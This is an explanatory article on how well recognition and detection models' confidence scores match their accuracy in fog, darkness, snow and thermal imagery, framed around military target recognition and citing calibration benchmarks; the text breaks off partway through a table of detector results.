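# Confidence calibration and self-assessed reliability of recognition models in bad weather and poor light

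## What does a recognition model's confidence score mean?

A recognition model is a program that names the objects in an image and gives each name a confidence score between 0 and 1. Confidence calibration is how closely those scores match the share of names that are right. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software, which finds and names military objects in sensor images, also produces such scores. Suppose an ATR system labels a vehicle in a foggy image "tank, 0.95". In fog, the share of such labels that are right may be far from the 19 in 20 that an operator would naturally expect from the score.

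*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Maven Smart System, US military software that applies computer vision to sensor data and highlights images for analysts looking for targets. Soldiers told the research team that they had noticed the algorithm's performance drop as the weather shifted. It still worked, and the developers later improved it. But an operator can handle a drop in accuracy much more easily if the model's confidence scores drop too.

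### From image to score

A camera produces an array of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An ordinary camera records visible light, mostly reflected sunlight or lamplight, in three colour bands. A thermal infrared camera records the heat radiation that objects give off, so it works in the dark. But leftover heat in pavement and vehicles can strongly resemble a pedestrian at low resolution, as *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) notes in its study of detecting people in infrared images from drones.

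A neural network passes the array through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of brightness, later ones to larger arrangements, such as a gun barrel above a set of tracks. The result is a list of numbers called features. A last layer then forms one weighted sum of the features for each class on the model's list. These sums are the logits, raw scores that can take any value, positive or negative. Most classifiers turn the logits z into numbers that behave like probabilities with the softmax function:

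pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here pₖ is the output for class k, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the classes. If the logits for tank, truck and armoured carrier are 5, 2 and 0, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1. These add up to 156.8, so the output for tank is 148.4 / 156.8, or 0.95. The model's answer is the class with the largest output, and that output is its confidence score.

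The exponential makes the score very sensitive to the scale of the logits. Halving all three lowers the tank's score to 0.77, and doubling them raises it to 0.997. The order of the classes stays the same, which is why temperature scaling, a common correction, can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. The outputs also add up to 1 whatever the image shows. If the object in the fog is a haystack, softmax still divides all the probability among tank, truck and armoured carrier.

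This arithmetic does not take into account how often the model has been right. There is still some reason to hope that the scores will match that frequency, because training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note that with unlimited data a loss of this type reaches its minimum only when the model is perfectly calibrated. But real training sets are finite, and a network can fit them too closely.

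### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with a score of 0.8 should be right. Minderer and colleagues also state a stricter version, in which the scores for all the classes, not just the winning one, have to match the observed frequencies. An operator who sees one label and one number mostly needs the weaker version.

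Calibration is defined over a group of answers, so it depends on which images are in the group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with a score of 0.95 and 950 of them are right, which is perfect calibration. Suppose also that 900 of the images were clear and 100 were foggy, and that the model was right on 873 of the clear ones and 77 of the foggy ones. Its accuracy was then 97% in clear air and 77% in fog, a difference hidden by the total. These numbers are invented, but the effect occurs in real models. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, tested a model on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and found that its calibration error grew toward the edges of the picture. For the tank in the fog, a calibration figure from a mixed test set is therefore weak evidence. The operator needs to know how often the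 system was right at 0.95 on similar foggy images.

Researchers draw a reliability diagram to see how far a model departs from perfect calibration. They sort the model's answers on a labelled test set into bins by confidence, for example 15 bins of equal width, and plot the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, meaning the scores are higher than the share of answers that were right, and points above it show underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few images.

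The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

For each bin m, accₘ is the share of correct answers, confₘ is the average confidence, and nₘ is the number of answers; n is the total across all bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 60 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the upper bin and zero in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

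That 0.10 does not describe either group. An operator who acts only on high scores faces the full gap of 0.20. For uses where the worst case matters, Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. The ECE also ignores the direction of each gap, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is also hard to estimate. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If a bin holds 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, of which 90 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80 are right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so it adds nothing to the ECE. In bins with few images, chance alone can produce apparent error. With ten images and a true accuracy of 0.9, the observed accuracy typically differs from the true one by about 0.09. Minderer and colleagues found that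 changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration within one family of models. Small differences in ECE between two models, or between a clear test set and a small foggy one, therefore deserve some suspicion.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

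### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are right. Calibration is how closely its confidence scores match that share. The scores can also be useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model can do well on any one of these three and badly on another.

A model that is right on 65% of its images and gives every answer a confidence of 0.65 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its scores don't help an operator who has time to check only ten labels out of a hundred choose which ten. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy but gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, since its average score is near 0.99 and every label it scores at 0.98 is wrong. Yet every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, so an operator who knew to set a threshold of 0.985 could remove all the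 mistakes.

The 200-answer example lies between these extremes. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher score about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. Lowering the 0.9 scores to 0.7 would bring the ECE to zero but would not change the 55%, because the answers would keep the same ranking.

A model's accuracy can matter more than its calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two models from one family, one with a classification error 0.08 lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where the user could decline a low-confidence answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model led to a lower total penalty at every ratio they tried between the penalties for wrong and declined answers, as long as the user declined no more than about 70% of answers. However, the models differed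 far less in calibration than in accuracy, and Minderer and colleagues warn that real penalties are more complicated. Mistaking a bus for a tank, for example, can do more harm than other errors.

### What a detector's score refers to

The model discussed so far is a classifier, which gives one answer for a whole image, but the system in the opening case is a detector. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026) describes a detector's output as a set of triples, each with a box, a class and a score. The score has to cover more than whether the class is correct, because the box may contain nothing of interest or be in the wrong place.

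Detectors compute the confidence score in different ways. *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection* (2026) describes two current detectors. YOLO-E combines the probability that a region contains any object with the probability of the class given that there is one. If the two are multiplied, two probabilities of 0.95 give a score of only 0.90. GroundingDINO, which searches an image for objects that match a text, scores the match with each part of the text separately and keeps the highest value. Many detectors give no explicit probability for "background", so *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) derives one. It takes the probability, for each listed class, that the region does not belong to that class, and multiplies these probabilities as if they were independent.

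Later processing changes the confidence scores again. Detectors commonly discard weak and overlapping boxes before showing a result. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that such steps turned underconfident class scores into overconfident ones for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

Checking a confidence score also requires a definition of a correct detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A detection typically counts as correct if the class is right and the IoU is above 0.5. Küppers and colleagues define calibration for detectors on this basis, so 90 out of 100 boxes with a score of 0.9 should match a real object of the stated class.

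Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, argue that the usual pass-or-fail test throws information away. They show two detected cars with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48, for which the usual test makes the ideal scores 1 and 0, although the second box is plainly on a car. They would prefer the score to equal the expected IoU, which would make the ideal scores 0.74 and 0.48. Either convention is defensible, but 0.95 means something different under each, and an operator will rarely know which one the developers intended. The usual definition comes closer to answering whether the object is a tank, while the expected IoU is more useful to someone who needs its exact position.

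For small targets, whether a detection counts as correct can depend on the test used. In the infrared images Zhang and Su use, a person fills about 0.09% of the image on average. Shifting a box of 4 by 12 pixels two pixels sideways and one pixel down lowers its IoU with the true position to 0.30, which fails the usual test. The same shift leaves a box of 32 by 96 pixels at about 0.87. Zhang and Su found that 83.8% of the detections that fell below the IoU threshold and had no other target nearby counted as correct under a measure based on the distance between boxes. A distant tank is also a small target, so some of the apparent miscalibration at long range may come from how detections are scored as correct.

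A detector also has an operating threshold, the score above which it reports a detection. Users must set this threshold, for instance at 0.5, before they deploy the system (*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, 2025). The threshold affects the measured calibration. Of five detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues compared, the one with the highest calibration error at a threshold of 0.30 had the lowest at 0.70.

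Objects that the detector misses have no score, so they don't count toward its calibration. Küppers and colleagues acknowledge this about their own definition, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same gap for several newer measures that account for box position. A detector could miss half the tanks in a fog bank and still be perfectly calibrated on the rest. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) also points out that ordinary detectors give no probability that a region is unoccupied, so a lack of detections is no assurance that an area is empty.

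### Are neural networks overconfident?

People often treat the best-known finding in this field as if it were a law. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with ResNet-110, a much deeper modern one, on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny colour images in 100 classes. ResNet-110 was more accurate, but its confidence scores were systematically too high, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet. On most of the image and text datasets they tried, modern networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

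Guo and colleagues' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. A larger network has more capacity to do this. In one training run, the loss on unseen images got worse while the error on the same images fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities became less reliable. They found that depth, width and some training practices of the time were associated with worse calibration, but did not claim to have shown causes.

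Four years later, Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found no general trend for more accurate models to be worse calibrated. Some of the newest families were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated, including MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which adapts a design first made for language to images. Unlike ResNet, neither relies on convolution, which slides small filters across an image. The researchers suspected that the architecture explained the difference, because the amount of training data did not. In one comparison, they pretrained the same network on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185.

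Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer models give confidence scores that are too low on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images with an ECE of 0.094, mostly from underconfidence, while an older Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. On four sets of medical images, by contrast, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. An operator therefore cannot apply a standard discount to a score of 0.95, because the size and even the direction of the error depend on the model and the kind of image. Results from web photographs are a poor guide to thermal images of vehicles.

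### Fog, unfamiliar vehicles and two kinds of doubt

All of these measurements evaluate a model on a particular set of images. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists changes in weather, lighting and sensor as common causes.

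Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but the relation between an image and its correct label is assumed to stay the same. A tank looks different in fog, but "tank" is still on the model's list of labels. Deshmukh and colleagues use the move from clear to foggy weather as an example. Calibration is still possible, at least in principle. If fog cuts the model's accuracy to 60%, scores of around 0.6 would be well calibrated.

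An unknown class is a type of object that was absent from training, such as a new model of rocket launcher. Every class the model can choose is wrong for that object, so the only calibrated score would be 0. Softmax cannot produce that score. With three classes, for example, its largest output is always at least one third and can be 0.95. Lowering the scores a little does not solve this problem, so the system needs some way to flag the input as unknown.

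Uncertainty about a single image can also have different sources. Data uncertainty comes from the image itself. If fog makes a tank and a self-propelled gun look the same, more training will not help the model distinguish them, though a closer look or another sensor might. Model uncertainty comes from too little relevant training data. A snow-covered tank in a sharp picture may be obvious to a person but difficult for a network trained without images of snow, and adding such images to the training set would help. A foggy image can involve both types of uncertainty if the fog hides detail and the training set contained little fog. The softmax formula has no term for the amount of relevant training data, so a model can give a score of 0.95 whether it was trained on thousands of similar images or none.

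## Why can bad weather or darkness make a model confidently wrong?

Fog affects a camera image in two ways. Its droplets scatter some of a target's light away before it reaches the lens. They also scatter daylight into the lens, which lays a pale veil over the scene. The standard model, which Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use to add artificial fog to clear photographs, combines the two effects:

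I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the brightness a point would have in clear air, I is the brightness the camera records, and A is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the point's own light that reaches the camera. It falls with distance d, and falls faster in dense fog, where the scattering coefficient β is larger.

*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) defines visibility as the greatest distance at which t is at least 0.05, which is about 3/β. The fog adds the same light to a target as to the ground right behind it, so the contrast between them shrinks in proportion to t. When visibility is 500 m, β is about 0.006 per metre, so a target at 250 m keeps about 22% of its contrast (t = exp(−1.5)) and one at 500 m keeps about 5% (t = exp(−3)).

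Suppose a foggy picture shows three dark tanks, 50 m, 250 m and 500 m away. In clear air, each would differ from the field behind it by 51 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. If the levels are proportional to light, the fog cuts that difference to about 38 levels (74%) for the nearest tank, 11 for the middle one, and two or three for the farthest, where camera noise can easily hide it. If a detector gives all three a score of 0.95, the scores differ greatly in reliability, and labelling the whole image "foggy" doesn't show which ones to trust more.

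Published visibilities also depend on the contrast threshold used to define them. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (Fauzan and Surya, 2026) uses 2% instead of 5%, which would give the fog in this example a visibility of about 650 m.

The equation assumes a constant A, which generally holds only by day, and *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) notes that the equation no longer applies in rain and snow, whose particles are unevenly spread and change quickly. Darkness makes images noisier. Light arrives in random amounts, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons typically varies by about 1%, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10%. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026), detectors trained on clear daytime scenes performed worst at night.

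### A classifier cannot answer "cannot tell"

If an image contains no information and four classes are equally common, any model will be right 25% of the time. Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so the model is calibrated only if it gives each class a probability of 25%. If it gives any class more than that, it is overconfident. Ordinary training does little to teach a network such even scores, because every training image comes with one correct label.

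Fauzan and Surya tested this with five small vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They added synthetic fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked the models to identify a marked object from four possible answers. Without added fog, the model Qwen3-VL-2B was right 99% of the time. In the thickest fog it was right 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, but its average confidence was still 0.81.

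On a plain grey image, four of the five models had an average confidence between 0.68 and 0.84, with Qwen3-VL-2B at 0.82. For all five, the average was within 0.01 of the one in the thickest fog. This is probably because, in the fog equation, every pixel approaches the same value A as t approaches zero, so the confidence score approaches whatever the network gives for a blank picture.

When Fauzan and Surya added the answer "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", Qwen3-VL-2B chose it for 85% of the blank images. The model's internal calculations evidently contained some sign that the image was useless, but the four-way confidence score did not reflect it. The extra answer helped less with yes-or-no questions. When asked whether the marked object was, for example, a car, the same model answered "No" in thick fog with a confidence of about 1.00 and almost never chose "cannot tell".

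### Does a network become more confident far from its training data?

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that one common type of network makes high-confidence predictions on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

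Multiplying all the pixel values of an image by a growing factor α eventually moves the input into a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on, each logit changes linearly with α, and the one with the steepest slope grows further ahead of the rest. If two logits grow as 2α and 1.5α, softmax gives the larger one a probability of 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, so it only delays this rise in confidence.

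The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is very likely true of a trained network. It also assumes that the input can grow without limit, which is false for images because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, but they found that the method behind it can still produce confident errors on them. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. On each of four standard datasets, at least 98% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%.

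Fog moves an image's pixels toward a uniform grey instead of outward, and moderate fog leaves the road, the skyline and many outlines in place. The theorem therefore doesn't predict a high score for a tank in fog, but it does show that an ordinary ReLU network has no built-in tendency to lower its confidence as inputs become stranger.

Hein and colleagues' results for unfamiliar but valid images are more relevant to weather. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new images of those classes. On photographs of house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong, its average confidence fell only to 0.80.

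### Shortcuts that point to the wrong class

A network can learn any pattern that helps it predict the labels, whether or not the pattern belongs to the object. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a boat on a blue background, where the blue may be an easier cue than the boat. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists image textures and background artifacts among these shortcuts.

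Suppose most tanks in a training set stood in green fields and most trucks on pale roads. The model's choice between the two depends on the tank logit minus the truck logit. In a clear view of a tank in a field, the shape might add 4 to this difference and the green background 2, and the total of 6 gives "tank, 0.998". If fog hides the field and most of the shape, leaving a total of 1, the model answers "tank, 0.73". In falling snow, the shape might again add only 1, while the white ground, which resembles a pale road, subtracts 4. The total of −3 gives "truck, 0.95". These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how losing evidence lowers the model's confidence, while gaining false evidence can make it confidently wrong.

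In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zhang and colleagues argue that reliance on fine detail is a main cause of overconfidence in changed conditions. Networks often use fine detail as a shortcut, they write, and changes in weather, lighting and sensors mostly alter that detail. Such a network might, for example, misclassify a vehicle because of image noise even though the vehicle's overall shape has not changed.

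Researchers disagree about how much networks depend on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys small shapes. People kept 76% in the same test, and a newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 65%. Models trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. So for a camera on the ground, losing a small shape such as a gun barrel may matter more than losing surface texture, while for an overhead view both are a concern.

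### When the score falls and the target disappears

Poor visibility can also make a network less confident. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found across eight datasets that the less an input resembled the training data, the closer the output usually came to a constant. This constant was roughly the best prediction possible without using the image. For a classifier, that means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training set.

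Their explanation is that a layer's weights respond mainly to the kinds of variation found in the training images. An unfamiliar image produces features that only partly match these, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants determine the output. With three equally common classes, each would get a probability near 0.33. But if 80% of the training vehicles were trucks, the output would drift toward a confident 0.8 for "truck". Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, such as images altered on purpose to fool a network, and they cannot yet say exactly when the tendency holds. It clearly didn't keep the four vision-language models from being confident on a blank image.

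The same drift would usually make a detector report nothing. Nearly all the regions that a detector examines in training contain no object, so by default it gives every class a low score, and the operating threshold then removes the box. If fog lowers a tank's score from 0.95 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the operator sees no box, rather than a box with a low score. Some detectors first propose regions that may contain an object and then classify them. These can lose a target even earlier because, as Deshmukh and colleagues point out, later stages cannot recover an object that no proposal covers.

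Tests of detectors mostly show this second outcome. In *RT-SDGOD*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gradually worsened the weather and lighting in clear daytime images. The share of missed objects rose steadily, while the share of detected objects given the wrong class rose only slightly. This second figure may understate the problem, because a missed object can't be counted as misclassified. They also found that high scores often depended on a few small areas of an object. Covering those areas made the score drop sharply, but covering random areas of similar size barely changed it.

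*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a drone detector in ten densities of synthetic fog. The detector found 92% of the drones in clear air but only 38% at the third-lightest density. The boxes that remained were still well placed, but the share of detections that were false rose with the fog. The detector had only one class, so the test could not show whether fog makes a detector confuse one kind of target with another.

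A system is therefore more likely to miss an object than to misname it when the weather mainly removes evidence and the system is allowed to report nothing, as with a distant vehicle in uniform fog. Confident misnaming is more likely when the system has to choose a class, when snow, glare or noise adds patterns typical of another class, or when fog hides the one part that distinguishes two similar vehicles.

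### Why a lower score can still be too high

A simple calculation shows how confidence can fall more slowly than accuracy. Suppose tanks and trucks are equally common, and a model reduces each image to one number. In clear images, this number averages +2 for tanks and −2 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. The model learns from clear images how confident to be at each value, and it applies the same rule in fog.

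| Condition | Answers that are right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 98% | 0.98 |
| 22% of contrast left, same random spread | 67% | 0.88 |
| 5% of contrast left, same random spread | 54% | 0.87 |
| 22% of contrast left, spread shrinks equally | 98% | 0.83 |

In the second and third rows, the random spread comes from the camera, so fog weakens the signal but not the noise. The model treats the noise as evidence, and its confidence stays high while its accuracy approaches chance. In the last row, the spread comes from differences between the vehicles, which fog weakens as much as the signal. The model makes no more mistakes than before, but its confidence is now too low. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation suggests that thin fog in good light can cause underconfidence, while thick fog or darkness can cause overconfidence.

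SmolVLM2, the fifth model in Fauzan and Surya's test, went from underconfident to overconfident as visibility fell, even though its confidence dropped by almost half. At a visibility of 62.5 m, it was right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 0.70. At 7.8 m, it was right only 28% of the time with an average confidence of 0.39. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes, in its summary of earlier work on detectors in fog, that recalibration can correct such a gap without restoring the lost accuracy.

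### Infrared images can mislead in clear air

Fog and rain can weaken a thermal infrared camera's image too. Levy Birkental and colleagues cite reports of this happening during the drone sightings that closed London's Gatwick Airport for 36 hours. Even in clear air, a vehicle's appearance in infrared depends on how warm its parts are compared with their surroundings, which depends on what the vehicle has been doing. A tank that has just driven has a hot engine deck, exhaust and tracks. After a night with the engine off, the same tank may be colder than the ground and appear dark where it used to be bright. In between, as the ground and the vehicle warm or cool at different rates, their temperatures can briefly match and much of the outline disappears, an effect called thermal crossover. A network trained mostly on vehicles with warm engines can therefore receive a sharp, noise-free image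 that is very unlike its training data, and a check for fog or blur would find nothing wrong.

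## How much does calibration worsen when weather and light change?

Most measurements of calibration in bad weather come from photographs that researchers have digitally corrupted. The standard collections, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-C, contain copies of an ordinary dataset's test images, corrupted in more than a dozen ways at five levels of severity. The corruptions include fog, frost, snow and brightness, as well as blur, camera noise and heavy compression. Because the objects stay the same, any change in a model's expected calibration error (ECE) must come from the corruption.

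### The founding study

Most later work starts from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested each on 80 corrupted versions of its test set, covering 16 types of damage at five severities. They compared the ordinary softmax score with a temperature-scaled score fitted on clean images, and with several methods meant to capture model uncertainty. These included dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off and averages the results, and an ensemble, which averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks.

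Accuracy and calibration both worsened for every method as the image corruption became more severe. The table gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, in that order, of expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted ImageNet test sets.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
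| Dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10 the spread was wider. The median for ordinary softmax was 0.127 and the upper quartile 0.288.

Temperature scaling worked well on clean and lightly damaged images, but its ECE rose steeply as the damage grew, reaching 0.18 or more in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests. That was better than no correction, but on a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction. In general, good calibration on clean data was a poor guide to calibration on shifted data. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or heavy damage, so the ensemble's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters.

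These quartiles mix weather with blur, noise and compression, so they don't show how much of the error comes from fog or snow. *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues, 2026) reports each corruption type separately for a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100-C. The model's ECE on clean images was 0.11.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
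|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Fog | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Frost | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Shot noise | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The lightest fog barely changed calibration error, while the heaviest tripled it. Snow and frost raised it more than fog did at low severity, but their effect levelled off as severity increased. The benchmark has no night images, because its brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The nearest substitute is shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light in a dark scene, and it raised the error far more than any of the weather types.

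Temperature scaling fitted on clean images lowered the ECE in the heaviest fog only from 0.33 to 0.30. This agrees with Ovadia and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the correction did little even on clean images, where the ECE fell from 0.108 to 0.094.

### Do newer networks behave differently?

Hekler and colleagues found an exception to the rule that calibration worsens as images become more corrupted. They tested six networks on 19 types of corruption at five severities. The ECE rose with severity for the older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin, a related transformer), as in 2019, but fell for the newer ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA.

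The newer networks still lost accuracy on damaged images, as expected. But they start out underconfident on clean images, and damage lowers their accuracy faster than their confidence, so the two get closer at first. In an invented example, a model is right on 86% of clean images with an average confidence of 0.77, and on 60% of damaged ones with an average confidence of 0.58. The gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02 while the share of errors almost triples. ECE can therefore fall even as the model becomes much less useful.

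Newer and older networks also differed in this way on undamaged photographs. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new pictures that were collected by ImageNet's original method and that models find somewhat harder, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer networks' underconfidence on clean images had partly offset overconfidence on damaged ones, and correcting it removed that protection. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5.

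This margin probably would not carry over to unusual kinds of image. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and tested them on damaged versions, the ECE rose with the error rate for every design they tried, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from training on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than from the architecture.

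*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that networks first trained on aerial and satellite images were worse calibrated on overhead views than general-purpose networks, although they should have an advantage there if that explanation is right. It compared the two groups on four sets of overhead images, under 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and the specialised group had the higher average ECE in all 15. On the two datasets where every network received the same colour images, the specialised group's average was higher in 14 combinations and tied at 0.03 under the mildest sensor noise. The two studies' results can be reconciled if the amount or variety of the training images matters more than their subject, but neither study tested that.

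### How thick is benchmark fog?

ImageNet-C grades fog by severity from 1 to 5, which can't be compared directly with the visibility in a weather report. Fauzan and Surya therefore worked out the visibility at which their physical fog model would leave the same contrast as each level. The results were about 110, 82, 67, 65 and 55 m, with large differences between images. Unlike real fog, the benchmark's haze is also spread evenly over near and far objects.

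The fog in ImageNet-C was not thick enough to matter for the small vision-language models tested, so using that benchmark alone would have missed Qwen3-VL-2B's errors in thicker fog. The model named the marked object correctly in 97 to 98% of cases at every ImageNet-C severity, against 99% without fog. In the physical fog, it was still right 97% of the time at a visibility of 62.5 m, but this fell to 74% at 15.6 m and 38% at 7.8 m, and at 3.9 m it was only guessing.

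These distances apply to everyday photographs in which the typical scene is about 14 m deep, according to an estimate by another model. In the fog equation, contrast loss depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so objects ten times farther away would lose the same contrast at ten times the visibility. They would also look smaller, so a vehicle several hundred metres away could become unrecognisable in fog that forecasters would call moderate.

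Most of the models stayed confident in the thickest fog, so three of them had an ECE between 0.44 and 0.56. High confidence scores were hardly more trustworthy than the average. At visibilities of 15.6 m or less, in fog and in a similar simulation of murky water, answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right only 45 to 50% of the time.

As the fog thickened, the ranking of the answers by score stayed useful for longer than the calibration did. When one right and one wrong answer from Qwen3-VL-2B were picked at random, the right one had the higher score 98% of the time at 62.5 m and 89% at 15.6 m, but only 53% at 1.95 m, which is close to chance. So in some fog the scores are too high but still help to pick out likely mistakes.

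Asking such models to state their confidence in words or figures gave no better warning. *Know What You do not Know* (2025) tested three vision-language models on corrupted images and found that their stated confidence did not fall with their accuracy, especially when they had to count objects. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models. Their stated confidence barely changed when the images were degraded, but the probabilities behind their answers could still be used to detect errors.

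### Detectors on real roads

Real bad weather is harder to study, because nobody can photograph the same traffic with and without fog. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors to find cars, buses, trucks and people in 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American collection of driving video. They tested the detectors without further training on ACDC, a Swiss collection of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass. The others were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, which is based on a transformer.

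Mahin and colleagues measured accuracy as mAP50, a form of mean average precision. For each class, average precision summarises what share of a detector's boxes are right (precision) and what share of the real objects it finds (recall) as the confidence threshold falls. mAP50 is the mean of these values over all classes, where a box counts as right only if its IoU is at least 0.50. The losses in the table are relative to clear weather.

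| Detector | mAP50 lost in fog | mAP50 lost at night | ECE, clear | ECE, fog | ECE, rain | ECE, snow | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0% | 58% | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| YOLOv8m | 0% | 53% | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
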